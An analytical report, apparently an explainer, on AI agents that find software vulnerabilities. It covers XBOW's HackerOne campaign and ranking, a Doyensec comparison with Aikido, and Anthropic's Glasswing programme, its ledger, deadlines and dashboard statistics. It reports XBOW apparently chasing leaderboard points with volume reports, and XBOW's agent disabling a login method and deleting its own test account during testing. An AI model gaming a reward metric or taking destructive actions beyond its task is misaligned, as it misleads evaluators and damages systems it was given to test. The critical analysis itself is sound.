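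Programme owners rated 54 of the 885 reports critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Only 641 reports in the entire campaign were resolved, triaged or duplicate, so at least 244 of the 885 were not. A count of "critical and high" findings taken from these ratings could therefore include reports that companies had set aside. This makes the ratings weaker evidence than they seem against the critics quoted by CyberScoop, who thought XBOW was collecting easy, low-impact bugs.

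XBOW's post also claims that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners", but by its own count, companies had marked 245 reports informative or not applicable, and another 158 were awaiting a decision. XBOW had itself withdrawn most of the reports marked not applicable.

### What a place on the leaderboard rewards

The same post announced that XBOW had reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. Two months later, Waisman (2025) reported in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had come first worldwide for the second quarter of 2025, and took this as proof that AI could perform "at the highest level of security research".

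The ranking adds up reputation points, and HackerOne's *Reputation* explains how they are awarded. A report earns 7 points when a company triages or resolves it, and loses them if the company later closes it another way. A report closed as informative earns nothing. The finder loses 5 points for a report that the company marks not applicable, but none for a report the finder withdraws. A duplicate earns 2 points if the original was still secret and the company later resolved it. A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average.

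Under these rules, eight accepted reports without a bounty earn 56 points, and a single report that wins an exceptionally large bounty earns 57. Someone who sends many ordinary reports can therefore overtake someone who spends months on one difficult flaw. If every report were either accepted without a bounty or marked not applicable, a finder would gain points on average as long as more than 42% were accepted. Reports marked informative don't lower the score.

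The country ranking also covers only people who choose to show their country, and it counts points gained over a selected period, according to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*. It does not adjust for the size of a team or its computing budget. First place did show that companies had accepted XBOW's reports on a scale no automated tool had achieved before. It is much weaker evidence that the agent could match the best human researchers on a given target. XBOW stopped pursuing the ranking in August 2025 and turned to testing customers' software before release.

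### An independent test in 2026

XBOW's HackerOne record comes from XBOW itself, and outsiders can't inspect most of the reports. In May 2026 the security consultancy Doyensec published Carettoni and Trummer's *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, which compared XBOW with a rival agent, Aikido Attack. Doyensec's own staff examined every finding. Lbath and colleagues cite this study's 96% confirmation rate for Aikido. Aikido paid for the study and influenced some of its constraints, but Doyensec states that Aikido took no part in collecting or presenting the results.

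The testers drew two open-source web applications at random from a list of 442. Fider lets users suggest improvements to a product, and Photoview is a photo gallery. The testers paid each company $4,000 to test each application and gave both agents the source code. Doyensec's staff then checked every finding against the code and, where possible, on the running application.

| | Aikido | XBOW |
|---|---|---|
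| Findings in Fider, real / reported | 17 / 19 | 24 / 25 |
| Findings in Photoview, real / reported | 32 / 32 | 7 / 7 |
| Precision over both | 49 / 51 = 96% | 31 / 32 = 97% |
| Real findings whose severity Doyensec left unchanged | 34 / 49 = 69% | 21 / 31 = 68% |

XBOW's 97% is far above the 72% from HackerOne. Nine months of development may explain part of the difference, but the definition of success also changed. Doyensec counted a real finding with no impact as a true positive and rated it informational. Companies on HackerOne might have closed the same finding as informative, which counts as a failure in the 72%. According to the severity totals Aikido published, eight of each agent's findings were informational. Counting those as failures lowers the precision to 80% for Aikido and, by coincidence, 72% for XBOW.

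Duplicates also affected the totals. Seven of XBOW's findings in Fider had the same underlying cause, and counting them as one lowers XBOW's total from 31 to 25. Carettoni and Trummer didn't examine Aikido's findings in the same way, so comparing 49 with 25 wouldn't be fair either.

The agents' results overlapped surprisingly little. Doyensec matched only three findings across the two agents in Fider and four in Photoview, leaving 73 distinct real findings in total. Aikido found 67% of the 73 and XBOW found 42%. These are shares of the combined findings, not recall rates, and Doyensec suspected that closer review would find more matches. Still, each agent apparently missed most of what the other found, even though nearly everything either reported was real.

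Aikido's marketing page nevertheless describes the 49-to-31 result as "58% more coverage". "Coverage" suggests the share of existing flaws that was found, which Doyensec deliberately did not try to measure. The page also attributes the result to XBOW testing without access to the code, although Doyensec had uploaded the code for both applications to XBOW.

Some of the gap probably comes from how the products work. XBOW could log in as only one user, and its support staff recommended an administrator's account. That makes it hard to discover whether one ordinary user can see another's private data. XBOW's test of Fider also broke down once when the agent disabled the login method, once when it deleted its own test account, and twice when the server stopped responding. Carettoni and Trummer acknowledge that two applications are too few to show which agent is better in general.

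### Why 82 and 1,060 do not form a ranking

Big Sleep's 82 are flaws that maintainers had fixed by October 2026. XBOW's 1,060 are reports it had submitted by June 2025, before many of the recipients had reached a decision. XBOW submitted about twelve times as many reports as Big Sleep (1,060 to 87), but it had about one and a half times as many fixes (130 to 82).

The 82 and the 130 are still different kinds of result. At least 20 of Google's reports had been public for more than a year when Lbath and colleagues made their count, while most of XBOW's were under three months old. The fixes also differ in whom they protect and how soon. A fix to one company's website protects only that site's users, but does so as soon as the company makes the change, whereas a fix in SQLite eventually reaches the programs that use SQLite through other developers' updates.

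The two companies also had different incentives when choosing what to report. Google's expert could hold back anything doubtful, and there was no prize for a larger total. XBOW was competing for points on a platform that rewards accepted reports and ignores those marked informative, so it had good reason to submit findings that might be out of scope. Both totals leave out findings that staff rejected before reporting, so neither shows how often the agent was right before a person checked its work.

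## Anthropic's open-source programme: how flaws are found, checked and disclosed

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, publishes figures for every stage from candidate flaw to fix, unlike Google and XBOW. The figures cover only part of Anthropic's work.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. The company held it back from general release because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. In one test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten programs, while two earlier Claude models gained control of none.

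Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In October 2026 it began moving the members into a broader scheme with three levels of access for security professionals.

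### What outsiders can see of Project Glasswing

Under Glasswing, the partners use the model mainly to search software they build or maintain, and Anthropic runs its own search of open-source projects.

Little information is public about the partners' side. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Its introduction credits the same total to Anthropic and the partners together, so it is unclear whether the total includes Anthropic's own findings. The update also doesn't identify who confirmed the flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but the update doesn't give the rate.

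Until May, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic then allowed them to share findings with anyone, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards, according to Quartz (2026). They still don't have to publish anything. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that when Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own products and quietly fixes it, the flaw appears in no public count.

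Anthropic's own search had covered more than 1,000 open-source projects by May. On 2 November 2026, a public dashboard tracking its results showed 37,966 candidates and 629 patched flaws.

### How the agent searches a project

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple procedure. The researchers put a project and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet access, and start Claude Code there with Mythos Preview as its model. They prompt it with one paragraph that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code and tests suspected flaws on the running program, then either reports that it found nothing or writes up a flaw with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it.

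Hundreds of agents with the same instruction might all find the same flaw, so each one concentrates on a different file. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw, and the agents start with the highest-rated files. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that interprets data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5. In the invented picture viewer, the code that reads picture files would get a 5 and a list of colour names a 1. This saves money, but the agents may take a long time to reach a flaw in a harmless-looking file.

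AddressSanitizer confirms crashes caused by memory errors, but a crash may come from a test program that the agent wrote rather than from the software itself. The tool also doesn't detect flaws that involve no memory error. Carlini and colleagues' claim that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations" is therefore too strong in general, although all 112 bugs that they had sent to Firefox, found with an earlier model, proved real. They concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, but the dashboard also lists other kinds of flaws, such as a login bypass in the chat server Rocket.Chat.

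Finally, Anthropic gives each bug report to another copy of the model and asks it to confirm that the report is "real and interesting". This step should remove flaws that are technically valid but affect one user in a million. Because the same model writes and judges the reports, the second copy can repeat a misunderstanding made by the first. It is also unclear whether the published count of candidates is taken before or after this filter. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or hypothesis "before any triage", but doesn't specify whether the model's own filtering counts as triage.

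A search of the operating system OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means 40, the findings cost an average of less than $500 each, before any outside check.

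Another search found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that had survived years of fuzzing. The program numbers the slices that make up each video frame, and it also used one of those numbers to mean "no slice here". A real slice could get that number only in a frame with tens of thousands of slices, whereas a normal frame has a handful. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without triggering the problem. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical, because an attacker would struggle to do more with it than cause a crash.

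### Two routes to the maintainer

Suppose the agent has searched the picture viewer and written two reports. One describes the missing check on the caption's length. The other describes a similar overflow in the code that draws borders, but the agent overlooked an earlier function that limits the border's width. Both reports go on a list for human triage.

Anthropic may pass both reports to one of six outside security firms it has hired, giving priority to flaws of high or critical severity. The firm tries to reproduce both problems. It rejects the border report, confirms the caption flaw and rates its severity. After a check for an existing fix, the maintainer receives a report on only the caption flaw, with a proposed patch if one is available. The firm can't tell whether someone else has privately reported the flaw, or whether the maintainer will consider it worth fixing.

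Alternatively, Anthropic sends both reports straight to the maintainer, who then has to find out that the border report is wrong. Some maintainers prefer this. Someone who wrote the viewer may remember the limit on borders immediately, while a stranger might need an hour to find it. Early on, a researcher from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged Anthropic to submit all its findings in bulk without validating each one.

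Anthropic's account of when it sends findings directly to maintainers has changed. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were validating every report before it went out, and promised to announce any change to the process in advance. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked findings and said it sometimes did this at maintainers' request. On the November dashboard, Anthropic (2026) writes more broadly that some flaws go directly to maintainers "without the same independent check", and that this "also happens" on request. By then, 3,225 findings had gone directly to maintainers and 1,862 had gone through review first.

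Those numbers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which promises that every report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed. Anthropic's staff may have checked some of the direct reports, but the dashboard warns that these reports "may contain false positives".

### The shortage of reviewers and the opt-in scanner

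Anthropic can run more agents whenever it has the computing power, but a human reviewer must build an unfamiliar project, run the proof of concept, work out whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, and explain the result to a stranger. By early October 2026, people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

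Findings can also be delayed after human review, which Anthropic calls the "rate limiting step". By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, more than three times as many as had reached maintainers by the reviewed route. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic attributes part of the gap to its limited capacity for reporting. In the spring, some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

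On 8 October Anthropic offered maintainers a way to receive reports without waiting in the queue. Its OSS Scanner periodically searches enrolled projects for free with the company's strongest models. Maintainers receive the model's reports "without human review or triage", according to the announcement quoted in KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026). Like OSS-Fuzz, the service accepts established projects that matter for many users' security, and it usually rejects new projects and copies of existing ones. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says it is built for projects that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws.

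The argument for skipping the review is that the reports have improved. Anthropic writes that maintainers used to get "mostly slop" from language models and now get high-quality reports, and it cites the rise in CyberGym scores from under 20% to over 85%. The scores only weakly support this, because the main CyberGym task describes the flaw in advance and doesn't count false reports.

KIberblick notes that the scanner solves a problem for Anthropic, and that whether it helps maintainers depends on how much time they have. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, argues more bluntly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the scanner shifts validation work to maintainers. It points out that curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Enrolled projects have at least agreed to do this work, but some projects that get reports by the direct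 route may not have.

### What the ledger's hashes prove

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report, to give outsiders some evidence about flaws whose details are still secret. Each entry starts as a hash, a fixed-length string calculated from the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

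A toy version, simple enough to work out by hand, numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the word, and adds up the results. In March, a finder who has discovered the flaw in the viewer's copying code chooses the word COPY and publishes only its total, 181. The finder reveals the word in June, after the fix. The table shows this case and two others.

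| Total published in March | Word revealed in June | Recalculated total | Do the totals match? | Is there a flaw in that code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | COPY | 3 + 30 + 48 + 100 = 181 | Yes | Yes |
| 181 | LOAD | 12 + 30 + 3 + 16 = 61 | No | Yes |
| 135 | DRAW | 4 + 36 + 3 + 92 = 135 | Yes | No |

If somebody else finds a flaw in the loading code in May, the original finder can't claim to have meant LOAD all along, because LOAD gives a different total. But a finder who published a total in March for a drawing code flaw that doesn't exist would still pass the check in June. A match proves that the details existed when the finder published the total and that nobody has changed them since. It is not evidence that the flaw is real, that an AI system found it, or that nobody else had found it before.

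The toy sum is easy to cheat because many words add up to 181. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, a standard function whose 512-bit output is usually written as 128 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different texts with the same output, and changing a single character in a text changes the output completely. The hashed document includes the project, the flaw's location in the code, a description, the severity ratings, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a separate hash of the proof of concept.

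At first the ledger shows only the hash and a date. The status and severity ratings appear once Anthropic has sent the report. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure window closes. The Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that "disclosed" on this dashboard means that maintainers have received a report, not that the public can read it.

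Anthropic takes the "date committed" for each ledger entry from its own records and acknowledges that this date can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. The ledger first appeared on 22 May 2026. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a post for VulnCheck, that the ledger then had no updates until about the start of September, when Anthropic added many entries at once. If one of those entries is dated June, its hash proves only that the details existed by September.

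A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of thousands of guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. The ledger partly guards against this because withdrawn entries stay in it with their hash and date. However, most candidates never get an entry. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the number of candidates.

### The deadlines

Anthropic's current policy sets shorter deadlines for flaws the company reports on or after 1 January 2027. The earlier terms below come from Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (June 2026).

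| | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical and high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Possible extension if the maintainer is making progress | 14 days | 14 days |
| Usual wait after a patch before full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

For flaws that attackers are already using, the new policy allows 7 days, or 14 if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for more time. If a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the deadline expires.

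Garrity found the earlier wording contradictory. Anthropic promised in one sentence to release details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, and in another to wait 45 days after a patch. The new policy keeps both sentences but shortens the time periods. Anthropic probably means to release some information with the patch and the full technical account later.

The new deadline depends on a flaw's severity. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic would generally accept the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who lowers the rating from high to medium gains 15 days.

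Cutting the main deadline from 90 days to 30 is a bold step, because some maintainers have already asked for a slower pace. Anthropic's policy is to seek agreement on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project. Anthropic has also argued that models like Mythos make delays riskier, because attackers can find and exploit flaws faster. In May it put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks, well within the 30-day deadline. That average is probably too optimistic, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported by then, and an average over patched flaws leaves out the slow cases.

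Anthropic describes all these periods as targets. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day mark without Anthropic revealing them.

### CVE-2026-5194, from report to fix

wolfSSL is an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. When a device connects to a bank's website, software like wolfSSL examines the site's certificate, a digital document that a recognised authority has signed, to make sure that the site is genuine. wolfSSL omitted some of the necessary checks on certain signatures. Mythos Preview produced an exploit that could forge certificates, which would have let an attacker run a fake bank site that looked legitimate.

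The flaw's page in the ledger, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, and a copy of the CVE record, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 March | Anthropic logs the flaw and reports it, and wolfSSL acknowledges the report |
| 30 March | wolfSSL reserves a CVE number |
| 8 April | wolfSSL releases the fix |
| 9 April | wolfSSL publishes the CVE record |
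| 2 June | Anthropic publishes its analysis |

The fix took 13 days. Anthropic then waited 55 days before publishing, ten more than its usual period at the time, so the whole process took 68 days. The flaw's existence had been public since 9 April, when the CVE record listed versions from 3.12.0 up to but not including 5.9.1 as affected.

None of the six firms appears to have reviewed this flaw. The ledger lists no rating from any of them, and the page credits Anthropic's own security team with the triage. Claude and wolfSSL both rated the flaw critical, and its CVE record gives it a score of 9.3. That record credits Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic as the finder, while Anthropic's page credits Claude, so a search of CVE records for the names of AI models could miss it.

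No one can check the hash yet. Anthropic is withholding the original document because it mentions other findings that are still secret. The evidence that the flaw was real comes instead from wolfSSL, which fixed it and issued the CVE record.

An outside security firm, Calif, reported another flaw, CVE-2026-5446, to wolfSSL. The flaw involved a number that the encryption must never reuse. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the finding came from static analysis, and nobody had reproduced it on a running program when Anthropic sealed its report. Claude and Calif both rated its severity high, while wolfSSL rated it medium.

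## Reading Anthropic's figures: 37,966 candidates and 629 patches

Anthropic's dashboard of 2 November 2026 appears to be the latest, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the dashboard's totals for reports and patches on 30 November. The 18,000 issues were in Anthropic's internal systems and are counted separately. The dashboard's totals cover findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models since November 2025.

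| Total | Number | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that an outside security firm has examined |
| Judged real | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firm accepted |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Findings sent to maintainers after a firm had accepted them |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings sent to maintainers without that check |
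| All reported | 5,087 | Both routes together, in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Findings whose reports the maintainer has answered |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which the maintainer has since released a fix |
| CVE records | 230 | CVE numbers for any finding in the ledger |
| GitHub advisories | 503 | GitHub identifiers for any finding in the ledger |

### Why the totals are not a chain of subsets

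Each total is part of the one above it only in the first four rows. The firms never reviewed 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings, or 63%. The other 1,862 are 31% of the 6,009 findings judged real, so Anthropic had reported 31% of its confirmed flaws. Dividing all 5,087 reports by 6,009 gives 85%, which could wrongly suggest that Anthropic had reported most of them.

Anthropic counts a patch whether or not the maintainer answered the report, so some of the 629 patched flaws may not be among the 3,635 acknowledged ones. An acknowledgement may also be a rejection. The share of reports with a reply fell from 91% in May (1,451 of 1,596) to 71% in November. Maintainers may be answering less often or may not have reached the newest reports yet.

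Even a patch doesn't prove that Anthropic's report led to the fix, because somebody else may have reported the same flaw. The count probably also misses some patches, because Anthropic relies on Claude to search for fixes that maintainers make without publishing an advisory.

Anthropic reports more identifiers (733) than patches (629) because some flaws have both kinds of identifier and because it also counts identifiers for flaws without a patch. In May it counted only patched flaws with at least one identifier, of which there were 88, so part of the rise from 88 to 733 comes from the change in definition.

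Even CVE numbers don't match findings one to one. The dashboard publicly lists 95 CVE numbers for 91 findings, because four findings have two numbers each. One of the four, in the operating system FreeBSD, involves two separate mistakes, so two numbers seem right. For the other three, the dashboard gives the same description under both numbers. The extra number may cover what remained of the flaw after an incomplete fix, which the CVE rules allow, or it may have been assigned in error.

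Three GitHub advisories for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP each list the same three findings, which also have four CVE numbers between them. Adding up the advisories and CVE numbers gives seven, but Anthropic counts three findings.

### How many of the candidates are real

The firms have reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates (17%) and rejected 367. They have not reviewed the other 31,590, so any estimate of the number of real flaws depends almost entirely on what one assumes about those.

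| Assumption about the 31,590 | Real candidates | Share of all 37,966 |
|---|---|---|
| None is real | 6,009 | 16% |
| Half are real | 6,009 + 15,795 = 21,804 | 57% |
| 94.2% are real, as among those reviewed | about 35,800 | 94% |
| All are real | 6,009 + 31,590 = 37,599 | 99% |

Without further assumptions, the share could be anywhere from 16% to 99%. The lower limit is slightly too low, because maintainers have presumably patched some flaws that reached them without review. Even if all 629 patches were for such flaws, the limit would rise by less than two percentage points.

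A rate near the top of the range is more plausible than one near the bottom, but the reviewed candidates are not a random sample. In May, Claude had rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidates (27%) high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these, and the firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates of all severities. The firms had therefore reviewed only about 150 of the 16,817 candidates that Claude considered less serious, or less than 1%. The figure of 150 is approximate because Anthropic's own staff had assessed a few of the 1,752.

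Subtracting the published totals suggests that about 94% of those 150 were real. This is a little reassuring, since the milder findings were apparently real about as often as the severe ones. But the sample is tiny, and nobody has explained how it was chosen.

The backlog is also growing. Between 22 May and 2 November, the firms reviewed about 27 findings a day, while the list of candidates grew by about 91 a day. Part of that growth may come from adding other Claude models, since the May total covered only Mythos Preview. Even if the search stopped, the firms would need more than three years to review the rest at about 27 a day.

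### What the 94.2% includes

The "true positive rate" is 6,009 / 6,376 = 94.2%. Anthropic counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainer won't fix among the findings judged real. A flaw that the maintainer already knew about therefore raises the rate as much as a new one, and so does a flaw in code that an attacker can hardly reach.

Anthropic uses this definition because the firms reach their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report. It acknowledges that a firm can be wrong and calls the number of true positives "one proxy for impact". It considers the number of patches more reliable, though it lags.

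A small test of OSS Scanner, the opt-in service, shows how much duplicates can matter. Reviewers working for Anthropic examined 97 findings from 48 projects. According to KIberblick, 85 met the standard for a normal report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was false. Under the dashboard's definition, the true positive rate would be 96 / 97 = 99%, although only 88% of the findings were both real and new. If duplicates were equally common among the 6,009, about 5,300 would be new, or 83% of those reviewed. This is only illustrative because the test used an early version of the scanner and covered only high- and critical-severity findings.

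The rate has also risen more than new reviews can explain. The August column below combines 26 August figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) with the candidate and patch totals that Garrity took from the dashboard in early September.

| | 22 May | August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
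| Reviewed by firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reviewed but not judged real | 174 | 432 | 367 |
| True positive rate | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Between August and November, the number of reviewed findings rose by 1,368, but the number judged real rose by 1,433. If every newly reviewed finding was real and all earlier verdicts stood, the rate would be (4,576 + 1,368) / 6,376 = 93.2%, one percentage point below the published figure. At least 65 earlier rejections must therefore have been reversed or removed from the count.

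This could be harmless. A firm may have changed its mind after a second look, or Anthropic may have removed withdrawn findings from the total. But Anthropic's list of changes between updates doesn't mention it. The practical effect is small because about nine in ten reviewed findings held up in every update. However, the rise from 91.4% to 94.2% is poor evidence that the model has become more accurate.

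### May's forecast of nearly 3,900 serious flaws

In May, Anthropic predicted that its search would yield nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source code even if the model found nothing more. The calculation takes four steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that reviewers had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed findings that were real and still high or critical | 1,094 / 1,752 = 62.4% |
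| The same share of all 6,202 | 6,202 × 62.4% = 3,870 |

The last step assumes that the 4,450 unassessed candidates would qualify at the same rate as the 1,752 assessed ones. Without that assumption, the total could be anywhere from 1,094, if none of the unassessed candidates qualified, to 5,544, if all of them did.

From May to August, the firms reviewed another 3,108 findings and judged 2,850 of them (92%) real, a slightly higher share than in the first batch. So the early findings don't seem to have been unusually good. This supports the part of the forecast about whether the flaws are real, but it doesn't show whether reviewers again agreed with Claude on 62.4% of the findings it had rated serious.

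The forecast also counts each of the 6,202 candidates as a separate flaw, so its total of 3,870 looks more like a count of findings than of distinct flaws. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in its ledger (23%) as duplicates of its own other findings. If duplicates were equally common among the flaws in the forecast, 3,870 would fall to about 3,000. The real reduction may be smaller, because most of the duplicates probably came from unchecked reports.

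### Claude's severity ratings against those of firms and maintainers

The November dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. The ratings match exactly in 88% of cases. Claude rated 77% of these findings high or critical, and the firms 76%. Claude and the firms disagreed more about the most serious cases. Of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms rated 170 critical and most of the others high.

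The agreement was much weaker in May. Of the 1,587 findings that Claude rated high or critical and reviewers judged real, reviewers kept 1,094 (69%) in those two categories. In the November comparison, they kept 1,373 of 1,430 (96%). Claude's ratings may have improved, but which findings were included probably explains much of the difference. The November comparison covers only findings in the ledger, and severe flaws are reported first, so a finding that a firm downgraded to medium is more likely to be missing because it is still waiting to be reported.

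Maintainers disagree with Claude far more often. In November KIberblick, citing VulnCheck, reported that Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The figures come from an analysis that Garrity published on 8 September. It included only findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, so the two percentages cover the same findings and are comparable. Maintainers can therefore have given a high or critical rating to at most 56% (51.3 / 91.5) of the findings that Claude rated high or critical.

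Garrity doesn't say how many findings the percentages are based on. The number can't be very large, because a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory. Reports that maintainers rejected normally have no such rating, so the comparison leaves out the cases where maintainers disagreed most with Claude.

Anthropic attributes the differences to projects' own severity rules, which aren't available to Claude when it rates a vulnerability. Garrity suspects that the model makes a generic judgement because nobody with enough expertise has written it proper instructions. Both explanations could be true, but they are hard to test. As Garrity complained in June, the ledger contains the ratings but not the CVSS metrics behind them, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude's rating differs from a maintainer's on how easy an attack is or how much damage it does.

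### The totals that fell in November

The totals for all reported findings, directly reported findings and acknowledged findings were lower on 2 November than a month earlier. Anthropic explains that many of the reported findings turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. It stopped counting the duplicates, along with some findings it had withdrawn.

Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by 8 October. The November total is 3,225. Adding the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger gives 4,879, so removing duplicates probably explains almost the whole drop. If so, about a third of the unchecked reports described a flaw that Anthropic had also listed elsewhere.

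The lower total is the better count of flaws, but the earlier total was closer to the number of reports maintainers had to handle, because they had received the duplicates before Anthropic removed them.

### VulnCheck's criticism and the replies

On 9 November, VulnCheck published a harsh review of the programme. It argued that maintainers had fixed only 217 of 37,966 findings, just 15 of them since September, while duplicates had risen from 2 to more than 1,600. It also found 442 CVE records that credited Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVE records published in 2026, and knew of attacks using only two of these flaws.

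Both sides have a commercial interest. Garrity's posts end with advertisements for VulnCheck's data. Anthropic sells a code-scanning service, and its product page, *Claude Security*, cites more than 500 flaws that its researchers found in open-source software. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment by publication, so the replies come mainly from its published definitions and from KIberblick. KIberblick also has an interest, because it runs its own small AI-assisted search and reports that 80% of its 120 findings have been fixed.

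Most of VulnCheck's argument rests on the status column of Anthropic's ledger:

| Status in the ledger | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| Total | 2,736 | 7,349 |

VulnCheck gives the number of duplicates in November as 1,654 in one place and 1,670 in another. Only 1,654 makes the column add up.

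KIberblick objects that 217 is only the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", whereas Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws. The ledger probably marks a flaw as fixed only after its disclosure window closes. Anthropic hides project names until then, but in September Garrity could count 113 projects behind the 202 entries marked fixed at the time. While VulnCheck counted 15 new fixes, the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629, so the 15 seem to measure how slowly Anthropic updates and reveals its entries. That slowness is a reasonable complaint about the ledger, but it doesn't show that maintainers had almost stopped fixing flaws.

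VulnCheck's count of 442 CVE records also suggests that 217 is too low. It even exceeds the dashboard's 230, probably because VulnCheck includes any flaw credited to Anthropic, whether or not it is in the ledger. Garrity searches advisories by hand as well as changes to the Linux kernel. But the count doesn't cover all of Project Glasswing, because it leaves out flaws that partners quietly fixed in their own products.

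VulnCheck also describes the 7,349 ledger entries as findings "made public", though most are still little more than hashes. Poireault wrongly treats the 5,276 entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated vulnerabilities, when many are direct reports that no outside firm has checked.

In Anthropic's ledger, "duplicate" means that the entry is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise in duplicates mostly reflects poor sorting by Anthropic. VulnCheck takes the rise as evidence that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. But Anthropic marks flaws already known elsewhere as "withdrawn", a status it also uses for retractions and for entries replaced after an edit. Garrity found better evidence for VulnCheck's concern in September, when he reported that maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported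 them.

Two of the 442 vulnerabilities with CVE records are known to have been exploited. One of them, in the publishing software Ghost, let anyone read the site's database without logging in. VulnCheck treats the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a successful programme of private disclosure would also keep the number low.

VulnCheck's claim that repair is slow is better supported. Even with Anthropic's higher total, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported findings (629 of 5,087) by November, up from 6% (97 of 1,596) in May. The share was low partly because many reports were new. The ledger contained 2,298 reported findings in early September, including fixed ones, so more than half of November's 5,087 had been added in the previous two months. Most of those were probably still within the 90-day disclosure window, although Anthropic may have sent some of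 them well before it updated the ledger.

Recent reporting can't explain all of the delay. Even if all 629 patches were for the 2,298 older findings, 1,669 of those findings (73%) would still have had no patch in November. The true number may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicate and withdrawn findings from its totals, and these may include some of the older ones.

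## curl and wolfSSL: what maintainers accept as a vulnerability

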